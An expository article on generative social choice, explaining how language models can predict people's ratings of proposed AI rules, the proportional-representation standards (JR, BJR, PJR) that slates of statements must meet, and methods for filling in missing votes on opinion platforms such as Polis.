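# Generative Social Choice and the Prediction of Public Preferences on AI Rules

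## What it means to predict the public's ratings of AI rules

Generative social choice is a method for turning a group's written answers to a question into a short list of statements that represents the group in proportion to its opinions. Part of the work is done by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can continue or answer almost any text. Fish, Gölz and colleagues proposed the method in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) and tried it on the question of how far a chatbot should adapt to its user's tastes.

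The method suits a problem AI developers face when they write down how a chatbot should behave, including what it should refuse, how it should handle contested politics, and what it may remember about a user. Developers call such a document a specification, or sometimes a constitution. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that a small number of people usually make the important design choices in AI. They list many points where more people could contribute, from choosing training data to deciding whether to build a system at all. Written rules are among the easier places to start, because a layperson can read a rule and say whether it seems right.

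A developer that wants its rules to reflect the views of many people cannot ask everyone to rate every possible rule, because the possible rules are endless and each volunteer will rate only a few. Worse, the rule that most people would accept may be one that nobody has written yet.

### Voting on what is already on the ballot

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In the standard setting, voters rank a few options that are fixed in advance. Even then, the winner can depend on how the votes are counted. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) gives an example with eleven voters and four candidates. One voter ranks the candidates A, C, B, D; one ranks them A, C, D, B; four rank them C, A, B, D; and five rank them B, D, A, C. Candidate A beats each rival head to head. Candidate B wins the Borda count,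 which awards three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Candidate C wins by instant runoff, in which the candidate with the fewest votes drops out each round and those ballots pass to the voters' next choice. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no counting method fully solves this problem. With three or more options, no method can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how voters rank those two, and avoid letting a single voter dictate the result.

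A specification contains many rules, so choosing them is more like electing a committee, where voters fill several seats at once. These elections often use approval voting, in which each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable. If the seats go to the candidates with the most approvals, one large group can win them all. In a real vote on public projects in the Polish town of Wieliczka, funding by vote totals would have left 28% of voters without any project they had approved. A proportional rule cut that share to 18%.

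Opinion-mapping platforms let voters write the options as well as vote on them. On Polis, participants post short statements about a policy question and vote on each other's statements, and the software produces a report highlighting a few statements as representative. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up that shares the founding paper's short title, mentions that Polis has been used for national policymaking in Taiwan and Australia, and that the United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in peacebuilding. Choosing the highlighted statements is a committee election in which the statements are the candidates. Each participant sees only a small fraction of the statements, so most of the possible votes are missing. The report is also limited to statements that participants posted.

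### Two things a language model adds

Fish and colleagues identify two limits of voting over fixed options. First, an unlisted option cannot win. Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so an intermediate arrangement could not win even if far more people would have supported it. A language model can address this by writing new options. Second, organisers can learn very little from ballots about how people would rate texts they haven't seen, and they need some idea of this to know which new options are worth writing. Participants can instead explain their views in their own words, and the model can extrapolate from their explanations.

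Each ability corresponds to a type of query. In a discriminative query, the model is given one participant and one statement, and predicts the participant's rating. In a generative query, it is given a group of participants and a number *r*, and must produce the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. Suppose five people would rate statement X 4, 4, 1, 0 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and statement Y 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. With *r* = 2, X is the better answer because its second-highest rating is 4, while Y's is 3. With *r* = 5, Y is better because its lowest rating is 2, while X's is 0. Raising *r* therefore tends to shift the answer from a precise statement that a few people rate highly to one that everybody can accept.

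In their study of chatbot personalisation, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to give free-form answers and rate six example statements, each containing a rule, a reason for it and an illustration. The rating question was "to what extent does this statement capture your full opinion regarding chatbot personalization?", with answers from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4). A high rating means that the statement fits the person's opinion. The scale does not measure whether that person would want the rule imposed on a product that millions of others use.

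Fish and colleagues made their predictions with the base version of GPT-4. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers usually then tune it on human feedback, rewarding the kinds of answers that evaluators prefer. The main reason for using the base version was that OpenAI did not at the time reveal the tuned model's probabilities for each possible next word, which Fish and colleagues wanted in order to compute an average predicted rating. They also cite earlier findings that tuned models lean further than base models towards the opinions of certain demographic groups, which would bias every prediction in the same direction.

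Tuning on feedback is already a kind of election. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, point to a result that the standard procedure amounts to combining the evaluators' preferences by Borda count, so it has that rule's weaknesses. For example, someone can shift the outcome by adding near-copies of an option. A developer that has never consulted the public on its rules has still combined people's preferences, by a method it probably did not choose as a voting method.

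### Virtual democracy and what followed

The idea of predicting votes predates chatbots. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes virtual democracy, in which a computer learns a model of each person's preferences and feeds the predicted preferences into a voting rule. This approach is most attractive when asking people is expensive or a decision must be made immediately.

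Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for self-driving cars that face an unavoidable accident. They used data from Moral Machine, a website where 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 choices between pairs of accident outcomes, or about fourteen each. From each person's choices, they estimated how that person weighs features such as the number and age of the victims. They then merged the individual models into one, which the system uses to predict how the electorate would vote on the options in a new dilemma. They proved that, under the two standard models of noisy preference they consider, the option with the highest typical value in the merged model is accepted as a winner by every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The system can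 therefore choose that option with very little computation, without simulating an election.

The weak point is the merging of the models, which is done by averaging. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* reports that averages of this kind can underweight minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) studies the scheme under the simplifying assumption that everyone within a group thinks alike, and argues that the fairness problems it finds would not simply disappear if opinions within groups varied. One alternative is to keep the models separate, as in the sequential-decision work, where each country has its own model and approves the options that model ranks highest.

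Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, studied kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. They asked 100 people recruited online which patient attributes a policy ought to consider. Another 289 then chose between patients in all 28 pairings of eight profiles, which differed in age, drinking and general health. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94% of comparisons. The resulting weights served only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants, and in simulations their exact values hardly mattered beyond how they ranked the profiles. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and said that doctors, policymakers and participants in the exchange would have to help set any weights for real use.

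Noothigattu and colleagues criticized the kidney work because it involves no voting and because its weights are unsuited to how it uses them. If people choose a young patient over an old one nine times in ten, a transplant for the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much to society. Averaging ratings of AI rules is open to a similar objection, since a rating of 4 does not necessarily indicate twice as much agreement as a 2.

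Fish and colleagues place their work in this line, together with a project on food rescue, and say that the earlier systems all predict preferences over a fixed set of alternatives. That is not quite right for the self-driving cars, which could in principle meet infinitely many scenarios. But each scenario had to be described by features the designers had picked, and a proposed rule for a chatbot does not come in that form.

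Fish and colleagues cite as an inspiration a 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues, who tuned a language model to write a single consensus statement for people who disagree. Generative social choice instead produces several statements, each representing a different part of the group, and these may contradict one another. It also came with a proof, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls it the only method up to then with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation.

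### A proof that assumes perfect answers, then tests of the answers

Nobody can prove from GPT-4's internals that it will predict a given person's rating correctly, so Fish and colleagues split the work in two. They first assume that the model answers every query perfectly, and prove what a procedure built on such answers would achieve. Then they measure how good the real answers are.

With 100 participants and a slate of five statements, a bloc large enough to deserve a statement has 20 members. The procedure queries for the statement that maximises the twentieth-highest rating, adds it to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80, then 60, until everyone has a statement. If the queries are answered perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR), which means roughly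 that no bloc agreeing on a better statement is wholly ignored. The better statement can be any statement, including one nobody has thought of, whereas a guarantee about a committee election considers only the candidates on the ballot.

For the testing half, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 a participant's written answers and five of that person's six ratings, and had it predict the sixth. Doing this for every participant and statement gave 600 predictions, which were typically within one step of the real rating. The predictions also bunched towards the middle of the scale, which is partly unavoidable, since a true 4 can only be underestimated. Fish and colleagues regard the bunching as harmless because their procedure uses only the order of the ratings, so any stretching or squeezing that preserves the order leaves the slate unchanged. This only partly answers the objection about 4s and 2s,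 because the prediction they feed in is an average over the model's possible answers, and an average depends on the numbers attached to those answers.

Generative queries are harder to test than predicted ratings. Researchers can compare a predicted rating with the rating the person gives, but they can't check every possible statement to confirm that the model has found the best one. Fish and colleagues show that their implementation consistently produces statements with high agreement, which is weaker than what the proof assumes.

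*Generative Social Choice* calls its theory "future-proof" because better models will give more reliable answers while the theorems stay the same. But Boehmer and colleagues point out that the original guarantees break down when the answers are less than optimal. Their version allows for several kinds of error and proves an approximate guarantee that weakens gradually as the errors grow. It also limits the slate's total length, for example to 100 words, instead of fixing the number of statements. It works with unstructured text, and they tested it on drug reviews and a Polis deliberation. Someone who receives a slate "with guarantees" therefore needs to know how well the model predicted these participants' views on this topic, because the theorem shows little about the slate without that figure.

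### Summarising, predicting and acting for people

A language model can do three jobs in a public consultation, and they are easy to confuse because each may produce the same page of text.

A model can summarise what participants said. People can check the summary against the record, and participants can read it and object. Flanigan and Volić worry about organisers who collect free text, ask a model to condense it and treat the result as the public's judgment. They would rather have the model translate between everyday language and mathematical objects that people can inspect, and leave the judging to people.

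A language model can predict what participants would say about something they were never shown, and the prediction can be tested by asking them. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports such a test with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the two main candidates' programmes. Six language models, tuned on some of the choices, generally predicted the rest better than a rule that assumes people always side with the candidate of their own political camp. Adding the predicted choices to a random sample also gave a closer estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. These results measure different things, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. A model may therefore be good enough to estimate public opinion and still misjudge many individuals.

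A predicted preference can also act in people's place, taking effect as though they had expressed it. Augmented democracy, the term in Gudiño-Rosero's title, includes the possibility that citizens could train software agents to represent them. He treats accurate prediction as a requirement for such agents to extend anyone's participation. Accuracy alone seems insufficient, since correctly predicting a citizen's vote does not give an agent permission to cast it. A citizen may also change their mind after hearing a good argument, while an agent trained on last year's answers will keep voting the old way.

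Generative social choice uses predicted ratings to summarise participants' views. The participants have all given their opinions, but the statements on the slate are new, so a model estimates how participants would rate them. Whether anyone has acted in the participants' place depends on how the slate is used. A developer that copies it straight into a specification treats predicted ratings as consent, much as the self-driving car would. Fish and colleagues instead showed their five statements to a new sample of 100 US residents and asked how well any of the statements captured their views.

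## Defining proportional representation for a slate of statements

The guarantee that Fish and colleagues prove for their procedure is based on tests that social choice theorists devised for elected committees. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) show that a Polis list of the most supported statements can do badly on such tests. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, the list contains only statements from the majority's set.

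### Justified representation

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, set a minimum standard that such a list fails. They reason that if a slate has *k* places and there are *n* participants, a group of *n/k* participants who agree on something is large enough to deserve a place. A slate satisfies justified representation (JR) if, in every group of at least *n/k* participants who all approve some common statement, at least one member approves a statement on the slate.

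Aziz and colleagues proved that a slate meeting this standard exists for any set of ballots, and that a simple procedure finds one. The procedure picks the statement with the most approvals, sets aside the people who approve it, and repeats with those who remain until the slate is full. A finished slate is also easy to check by counting, for each statement left off, the people who approve it but nothing on the slate. The slate fails if any of these counts reaches *n/k*.

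Some rules that look proportional can fail JR. In the early 1900s Sweden briefly used a rule that fills seats one at a time, counting a voter's approvals at half weight after one of their candidates has won, a third after two, and so on. Aziz and colleagues report that it satisfies JR with up to five seats but can fail with six or more.

Justified representation (JR) is a weak requirement, though. In one example, 100 voters fill three seats. Ninety-eight of them approve both *a* and *b*, one approves only *c*, and one approves only *d*. The committee of *a*, *c* and *d* satisfies JR because every voter approves one of its members. Yet the 98 voters get only one seat, and the other two go to candidates with a single supporter each.

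Fish and colleagues use a smaller case with three participants and a slate of three statements. Two people approve *a* and *a′*, and the third approves *b* and *b′*. The slate {*a*, *b*, *b′*} passes JR, although two thirds of the participants approve only one of its three statements. This is a serious fault in a slate that readers will take as a picture of the group. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate that gives each opinion one statement of equal length passes a JR-style test, but its readers would think the group was evenly split.

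### Balanced justified representation

In all of these cases JR goes wrong because a single statement can stand for any number of people. Fish and colleagues therefore let each statement stand for only its fair share, and call the resulting standard balanced justified representation (BJR). Write u(*i*, *s*) for participant *i*'s rating of statement *s*. A slate satisfies BJR if it is possible to assign every participant to one statement on it, with *n/k* participants per statement (rounded up or down where that isn't a whole number), so that no group *G*, statement *s* and threshold θ meet all of these conditions at once:

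- *G* contains at least *n/k* participants;
- u(*i*, *s*) ≥ θ for every participant *i* in *G*;
- every participant in *G* rates the statement assigned to them below θ.

A bloc has a valid complaint if there is a statement, even an unwritten one, that every member would rate at θ or higher, while every member rates their assigned statement below θ. The complaint fails if even one member is assigned a statement they rate at θ or higher.

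With three participants and three places, *n/k* is 1, so each statement on the slate {*a*, *b*, *b′*} must be assigned exactly one person. The two people who like *a* cannot both be assigned to it, so one of them gets *b* or *b′*, which they rate 0. That person is a bloc of one who rates *a* at 1, so the slate fails with θ = 1. The slate {*a*, *a′*, *b*} passes.

If ratings are only 0 or 1, BJR without the requirement of equal shares becomes JR, because each person can then be assigned to the statement they like best. Fish and colleagues connect equal shares to Monroe's 1995 proposal to divide an electorate into groups of equal size, each with its own representative, so that people's preferences match their representative's as closely as possible.

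### A procedure that satisfies it

Fish and colleagues call their round-by-round procedure Process 1. It closely resembles a variant of the greedy procedure for JR that Aziz and colleagues describe. That variant removes only *n/k* of each winner's supporters instead of all of them. The main difference is that Process 1 uses ratings and searches all possible texts for each new statement.

Each round adds the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among the remaining participants is greatest, where *r* is the bloc size *n/k*, and then removes the *r* people predicted to rate that statement highest. If *n* is not divisible by *k*, the earlier rounds remove one more person than the later ones.

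Suppose there are six participants, two places, and only three possible statements, with these ratings:

| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Third-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A bloc has three members, so the process compares third-highest ratings and picks A. Participants 1, 2 and 3 like A most and leave. Among participants 4, 5 and 6, the third-highest rating is 0 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so B takes the second place. Everyone now has a statement they rate at 4 or more.

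A slate of A and C fails BJR, though it might seem to balance a strong view with a compromise. Participants 4, 5 and 6 rate neither statement above 3, and all of them rate B at 4 or higher. A slate of B and C fails for the same reason, because it leaves out A, which participants 1, 2 and 3 all rate above both B and C. Of the three possible pairs, only A and B satisfies BJR.

This always works if the queries are answered perfectly, and the proof is short. For any bloc and any statement that all its members rate at θ or higher, there must be a first round in which the process removes a member of the bloc, because it eventually removes everybody. At the start of that round the whole bloc is still present, so at least *r* of the remaining people rate the bloc's statement at θ or higher. The process picks the statement with the best *r*-th highest rating, so the winner's *r*-th highest rating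 is also at least θ. The *r* people who rate the winner highest leave in that round, and they include a member of the bloc. That member therefore has a statement they rate at θ or higher, so the bloc has no valid complaint.

The process needs few queries. With 100 participants and five places, it makes five generative queries and 300 predictions of ratings.

The guarantee is weaker than one might expect, because the proof covers only the first member of the bloc to leave. When the slate has one place, only the full set of participants is large enough to have a claim, and any of the three statements in the six-person example would satisfy BJR. The process would pick C, whose lowest rating is 3, but BJR alone would also allow A, which half the group dislikes. Aziz and colleagues note a similar weakness in JR, which, with one seat, permits a winner approved by only one voter even when everyone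 approves another candidate.

A natural way to strengthen BJR would be to let a bloc object whenever all its members prefer the same other statement to their own, regardless of how strongly they prefer it or how highly they rate their own. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can satisfy this test. Their example has three places and two separate trios of participants, each interested only in its own three statements. Within a trio, the first person rates α at 2 and γ at 1, the second rates β at 2 and α at 1, and the third rates γ at 2 and β at 1. At least one trio gets no more than one place. If that trio gets α, its second and third members both prefer β, and two people are enough to form a bloc. If it gets β or γ, a different pair can object in the same way. BJR avoids this problem by using a common threshold. The third person rates β at only 1, so the pair's threshold can be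 at most 1, and the second person already gets 1 from α.

### Why one statement per person

BJR treats each participant as having one representative on the slate. Measuring average agreement with the whole slate instead can hide differences between slates, as the six-person example shows. A, B and C each have an average rating of 3, so every possible slate of two, including C twice, also averages 3. If we count only each person's rating of their assigned statement, the best balanced assignment averages 5 for A and B, about 4.2 for A and C, about 3.8 for B and C, and 3 for C twice.

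Averaging ratings over the whole slate can favour vaguer statements. Fish and colleagues give an example with two participants and a slate of two statements. Each participant has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two bland statements that both rate 2. The bland pair averages 2 and the specific pair 1.5. Fish and colleagues prefer the specific pair because each participant then has a statement that says almost exactly what they think. It is also the only slate that satisfies BJR.

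The established ways of strengthening JR go in the other direction. Aziz and colleagues introduced extended justified representation, which requires any group of ℓ × *n/k* voters who approve the same ℓ candidates to contain someone who approves at least ℓ of the winners. The version for ratings adds up a person's ratings across the whole slate, so it favours the bland pair. This approach makes sense when people benefit from every item they like. Aziz and colleagues give the examples of films on an aeroplane, food at a banquet, and seats in an assembly, where a popular position might deserve several members who can speak to different sides of it.

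Which view fits AI rules depends on how the slate is used. If it is a report of opinion, one good statement per person seems right. If a developer writes all the statements into a specification, every user is subject to all of them. In the six-person example, participant 5 would then be subject to statement A, which they rate 0. BJR doesn't account for this because it checks only the statement assigned to each person. The slate would also leave out statement C, which nobody dislikes. A developer looking for one rule that most people can accept might do better with a slate of one statement.

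BJR is also neither stronger nor weaker than these other standards. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) sets out a weaker form of the extended version, proportional justified representation (PJR). When ℓ × *n/k* participants approve ℓ statements in common, PJR requires the slate to contain at least ℓ statements that are each approved by someone in the group. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people and four places in which a slate satisfies BJR but fails PJR. Three people approve both α and α′, and two of those three also approve a third statement. The other three people each approve only a statement of their own. A slate made of that third statement and the three individual ones satisfies BJR, because only one person has to take a statement they do not approve, and a bloc is 1.5 people. It fails PJR because the first three people,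 half of the participants, are owed two statements and the slate has only one that any of them approves. Rounding makes this possible, since *n/k* is not a whole number, and it should matter less when there are many participants per place.

Conversely, BJR can reject a slate even if everyone approves of at least one statement on it. Fish and colleagues construct a case with eight people and a slate of four statements, two with four supporters each and two with one each. BJR requires each statement to be assigned two people, so some people must be assigned to the unpopular statements instead of the popular ones they support. If two of those people support the same statement that isn't on the slate, they have a valid complaint, although each of them agrees with a statement on the slate. The assignment is a way to measure proportionality, and participants can still identify with any statement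 on the slate.

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, use a standard that requires no assignment. They study a chatbot that consults a few simulated people before it answers a contested question, and they want those few to be representative. A group of ℓ × *n/k* people is entitled to ℓ places on the slate. If all its members rate some unselected answer at *t* or higher, then at least ℓ answers on the slate must each be rated *t* or higher by someone in the group.

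This standard rejects {*a*, *b*, *b′*}, because the two people who like *a′* like only one statement on the slate between them. It also rejects the bland pair, since each participant could point to a statement they rate 3, and it accepts the specific pair. It rejects the slate in the six-person case too, where half the participants had a quarter of the slate. On these examples it looks at least as good as BJR. But Kraiczy and colleagues apply it to a list of answers that the simulated people have already given, so a bloc has no grounds for objection if the statement it would prefer is missing from that list. The version of BJR that Process 1 achieves also covers statements that nobody has proposed.

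### How many places

The minimum size for a group to have a claim depends on *k*. With five places on the slate, a group needs 20% of the participants, and with ten it needs 10%. A group of 8% has no claim in either case, even if its members agree on every detail. They may still find a statement on the slate that suits them, but BJR does not guarantee it.

The number of places, *k*, also affects what kind of statement appears. Process 1 gives the six participants C if there is one place, and A and B if there are two. With three places a bloc is two people, and the process picks A and B in its first two rounds. That leaves one person from each camp, and the best statement for this pair is C, so the slate is A, B and C. The remaining person from the first camp is assigned to C, which they rate 3, even though the slate includes A, which they rate 5. Someone who saw only the slate for two places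 would conclude that the group was polarised and would not learn that a compromise acceptable to everyone existed. An organiser should therefore probably settle *k* before seeing any results, or publish slates for several values of it.

Boehmer and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between nuance and the reader's attention, since more statements can capture finer positions but take more effort to read. Fixing *k* does not limit how much there is to read, because even a few statements can be very long. They therefore limit the total length and require support for each statement in proportion to its length. With 100 participants and a limit of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters and a 50-word statement needs 50. A group of 8% is now entitled to a statement, but one of at most eight words, which is hardly enough for a rule with a reason and an example.

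### How many people a generative query must see

Process 1 begins with a generative query about all *n* participants. For a language model to answer it, the prompt must contain enough information about each person for the model to predict what they would think of any statement. Participants in one of Fish and colleagues' surveys wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each, and when the method first appeared, GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. By August 2024, Fish and colleagues could give GPT-4o the written answers of all 100 participants in a single prompt. The answers of a million participants still will not fit, so it matters whether the process can work with a query about only some of them.

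Fish and colleagues prove that if every generative query covers at most (*n/k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people, no procedure can guarantee BJR, or even JR, however many queries it makes. With 100 participants and a slate of five statements, that limit is 16 people. Suppose all 100 participants approve one popular statement and, for every possible set of 16 people, there is a niche statement that only those 16 approve. Every query about 16 or fewer people may then return a niche statement, because everyone in the group approves it, just as they approve the popular one. Five niche statements satisfy at most 80 people, so at least 20 form a bloc that approves nothing on the slate. The slate fails JR because everyone in that bloc approves the popular statement.

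In principle, queries about *n/k* people, 20 in this case, are enough, because the process could query every possible group of 20 and keep the best answer. But there are more than 500 billion billion such groups. Fish and colleagues show that any procedure that always satisfies BJR needs at least (2/*k*)e^(*n*/12*k*) generative queries, even if each query can cover an eighth of all participants. For 10,000 participants and ten places, with up to 1,250 people in each prompt, this bound has 36 digits. For 100 participants and ten places it is less than one, so it is uninformative for a survey that small.

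Both results depend on there being many niche statements, each of which appeals to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. Fish and colleagues think real opinions have more structure, which they measure with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. Here, the VC dimension is the size *d* of the largest set of people that statements can divide in every possible way, where the people may hold any opinions the model of preferences allows. For each subset of those *d* people, some statement and threshold must exist such that everyone in the subset rates the statement at or above the threshold and everyone else in the set rates it below.

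Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people rate a statement higher the closer it is to their own position. Statements can divide two people in every way, appealing to both, neither, or either one alone. They cannot divide three people in every way, because any statement that appeals to both the left-hand and the right-hand person also appeals to the one between them. So *d* is 2. The niche statements in the impossibility proofs can divide far larger groups in every way, and *d* grows with the number of participants.

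If *d* is finite, a variant called Process 2 can use smaller generative queries. In each round it draws a random sample of participants and discards those who already have a statement. It then makes a generative query about the rest of the sample and adds the resulting statement to the slate. It predicts how every remaining participant, in the sample or not, would rate the new statement, and removes those who rate it highest. To leave a margin for sampling error, each round of a five-statement slate removes about 18% of the participants instead of 20%. The 10% left at the end are assigned to even out the shares, and they are too few to contain a whole bloc.

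Fish and colleagues prove that Process 2 satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if each sample contains about 16*Ck*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)) people, where *C* is a constant. The formula does not depend on the number of participants. They give an example in which opinions vary in three ways: socially conservative or liberal, fiscally conservative or liberal, and religious or secular. If people rate statements by how close the statements are to their own views in this three-dimensional space, the people who like a statement are those inside a sphere around it, and *d* is 4.

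The formula gives large samples. For five places, *d* = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the sample is about 194,000 × *C* people. Fish and colleagues do not give a value for *C*, and their proof as written needs one well above 1. Even with *C* = 1, a consultation with fewer than about 390,000 participants would gain nothing from sampling, because Process 2 uses everyone when the sample would be half the participants or more. Doubling *k* multiplies the sample by at least 16. Fish and colleagues also show that if statements have a maximum length, *d* is finite for any preferences, at roughly 20 times the number of words. For statements of 100 words, this gives a *d* of about 2,000 and a sample of some 20 million people. These are worst-case bounds, and far smaller samples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish that.

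Fish and colleagues conclude that the process can scale to "a national audience". This is true in the narrow sense that the theorem limits how many people the model must consider at once while it writes a statement. Process 2 still predicts the ratings of every participant who has not yet been removed, so a sample cannot stand in for everyone else. With a million participants and five places, it needs about 3.2 million predictions, each based on something the participant has written. The process has no information about people who never took part, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Such a guarantee requires a different kind of result, such as the one Kraiczy and colleagues prove for random samples under strong assumptions about how ratings are structured.

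## Filling in missing votes on opinion platforms

Fish and colleagues predict ratings from what each participant wrote. On Polis, the evidence about a participant is mostly their votes (agree, disagree or pass) on statements, and they have not voted on most statements.

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested ways of filling such tables on fourteen consultations from Polis, Remesh and Make.org. Six are listed here to show the range. The last column gives the number of votes divided by the number of cells.

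| Consultation | Participants | Statements | Votes | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tax debate (Make.org) | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 62% |
| Uber regulation in Taiwan (Polis) | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | 13% |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky (Polis) | 2,031 | 896 | 226,136 | 12% |
| Austrian climate policy (Polis) | 1,756 | 1,039 | 133,048 | 7% |
| Operation Marching Orders (Polis) | 6,289 | 2,160 | 536,923 | 4% |
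| Future of Europe (Make.org) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 0.4% |

Halpern and colleagues report 10.57 votes per participant for the Taiwanese data, or about 5% of the statements. The table implies 26, probably because the two groups counted participants differently. One of the 13 Polis conversations that Halpern and colleagues collected has 1,719 statements. In their simulations, they assume that each person votes on 20 statements, about 1% of that conversation.

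Polis maps opinion by reducing each participant's votes to two coordinates and grouping participants who land close together. Both steps need a number in every cell, so Polis replaces each missing vote with the statement's average vote. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) calls this problematic from a democratic standpoint, because it attributes attitudes to people who never agreed to them. Filling in the average also doesn't correct a statement's approval rate, because the average stays the same and still depends entirely on who voted.

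### Votes that are not missing at random

Suppose 100 participants need a slate of five statements, so any 20 people who approve the same statement have a claim to a place on it. Only 20 of the 100 have seen a certain statement, and 6 of them approved it. If the other 80 would approve it at the same rate, it would have 30 supporters, enough to claim a place. If only 10% of the 80 would approve it, it would have 14, which is too few. It reaches 20 only if at least 17.5% of the people who haven't seen it would approve it.

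The estimate can also be too low. If 2 of the 20 viewers approved a statement, the same reasoning gives 10 approvals, and the platform drops the statement. But if a quarter of the other 80 would have approved it, the true total is 22, and the platform has overlooked a bloc of supporters.

How much can be done about this depends on why the votes are missing. If the platform picked the 20 viewers by lottery, the votes are missing completely at random. With six approvals, the total could then be anywhere from roughly 15 to 50, and showing the statement to more people would narrow the range.

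Suppose instead that the participants fall into two camps, identifiable from their other votes. Of the 20 viewers, 12 belong to camp A and half of them approve, while the other eight belong to camp B and none approve. The 80 people who never saw the statement include 16 from camp A and 64 from camp B. A method that accounts for the camps predicts 8 approvals among the 80, which, added to the viewers' 6, gives the correct total of 14. Statisticians call such votes "missing at random", a confusing name which means that whether a vote is missing depends only on recorded data.

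Votes are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing opinions. For example, people who dislike a statement might tend to close the page when it appears, while their other votes look like everybody else's. Then no method that learns only from the table of votes can find the right total for that statement.

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes how Polis chooses which statements to show participants. The algorithm favours statements that either help explain differences in opinion or attract broad support. Early participants often miss statements that others post later. Members of some opinion groups also vote more than others, and analysing each group separately may not correct this, because the same imbalance can exist within a group.

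Some methods try to model why votes are missing as well as the votes themselves. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) tests one such method on 159,186 votes by 139 US senators on 1,648 bills, where votes are missing because a senator was absent or chose not to vote. Its score on one measure of ranking error was 0.342, slightly lower than all three competitors, which scored 0.348 to 0.355. The table of votes was about 70% full, and most opinion platforms give a method far less data to learn from.

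### Ways to guess a vote

Matrix factorisation gives each participant and each statement a short list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers until multiplying the lists together reproduces the votes people cast. Suppose a participant's numbers are 2 and −1. A statement with the numbers 1 and 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the method predicts agreement, while a statement with 0 and 3 scores −3, so it predicts disagreement. The numbers have no preset meanings, though they may end up tracking something like left and right. Because the method learns only from votes, it has no basis for predicting votes on a statement nobody has voted on. Collaborative filtering is simpler and fills in missing votes by copying those of participants with similar records.

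The text of the statements can also help predict missing votes. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The nearest-neighbour method finds the statement closest in meaning among those the participant has voted on, and copies that vote. This works for new statements, but it can copy the wrong vote when two statements share a subject and take opposite sides. Some methods combine text and votes by starting the factorisation from the statements' embeddings. A platform can also put a participant's past votes into a prompt and ask a language model how that person would vote on another statement. Doing so for every gap in the Future of Europe consultation would take more than 230 million predictions, so Lequeu and colleagues tried prompting on only three smaller consultations.

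Each method had to predict the 15% of votes that were hidden in each consultation. A neural network that treats the table of votes as a graph linking participants to statements had the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on agree votes and on disagree votes. Collaborative filtering also scored high, although it involves no training.

But accuracy on single votes was a poor guide to whether the completed table gave a fair picture of the group. The graph network ranked only fifth at keeping statements' approval rates within a plausible range and sixth at preserving the approval rates of separate groups. Collaborative filtering did worst on almost all such measures. The factorisation methods that start from embeddings offered the best compromise, as they were slightly less accurate than the graph network but caused much less distortion. No method kept 95% of the approval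 rates within the plausible range on any consultation. A plain factorisation model did best for groups, but it still misjudged the approval of the worst-predicted group by about 22 percentage points on average.

Rounding may be part of the problem, because every method in this comparison has to output either agree or disagree. If each of 80 people has a 30% chance of agreeing with a statement, the best guess for each of them is "disagree", and the predicted number who agree is 0. Adding up the probabilities instead gives 24. A platform that wants totals should therefore add up the probabilities rather than count the best guesses for each person.

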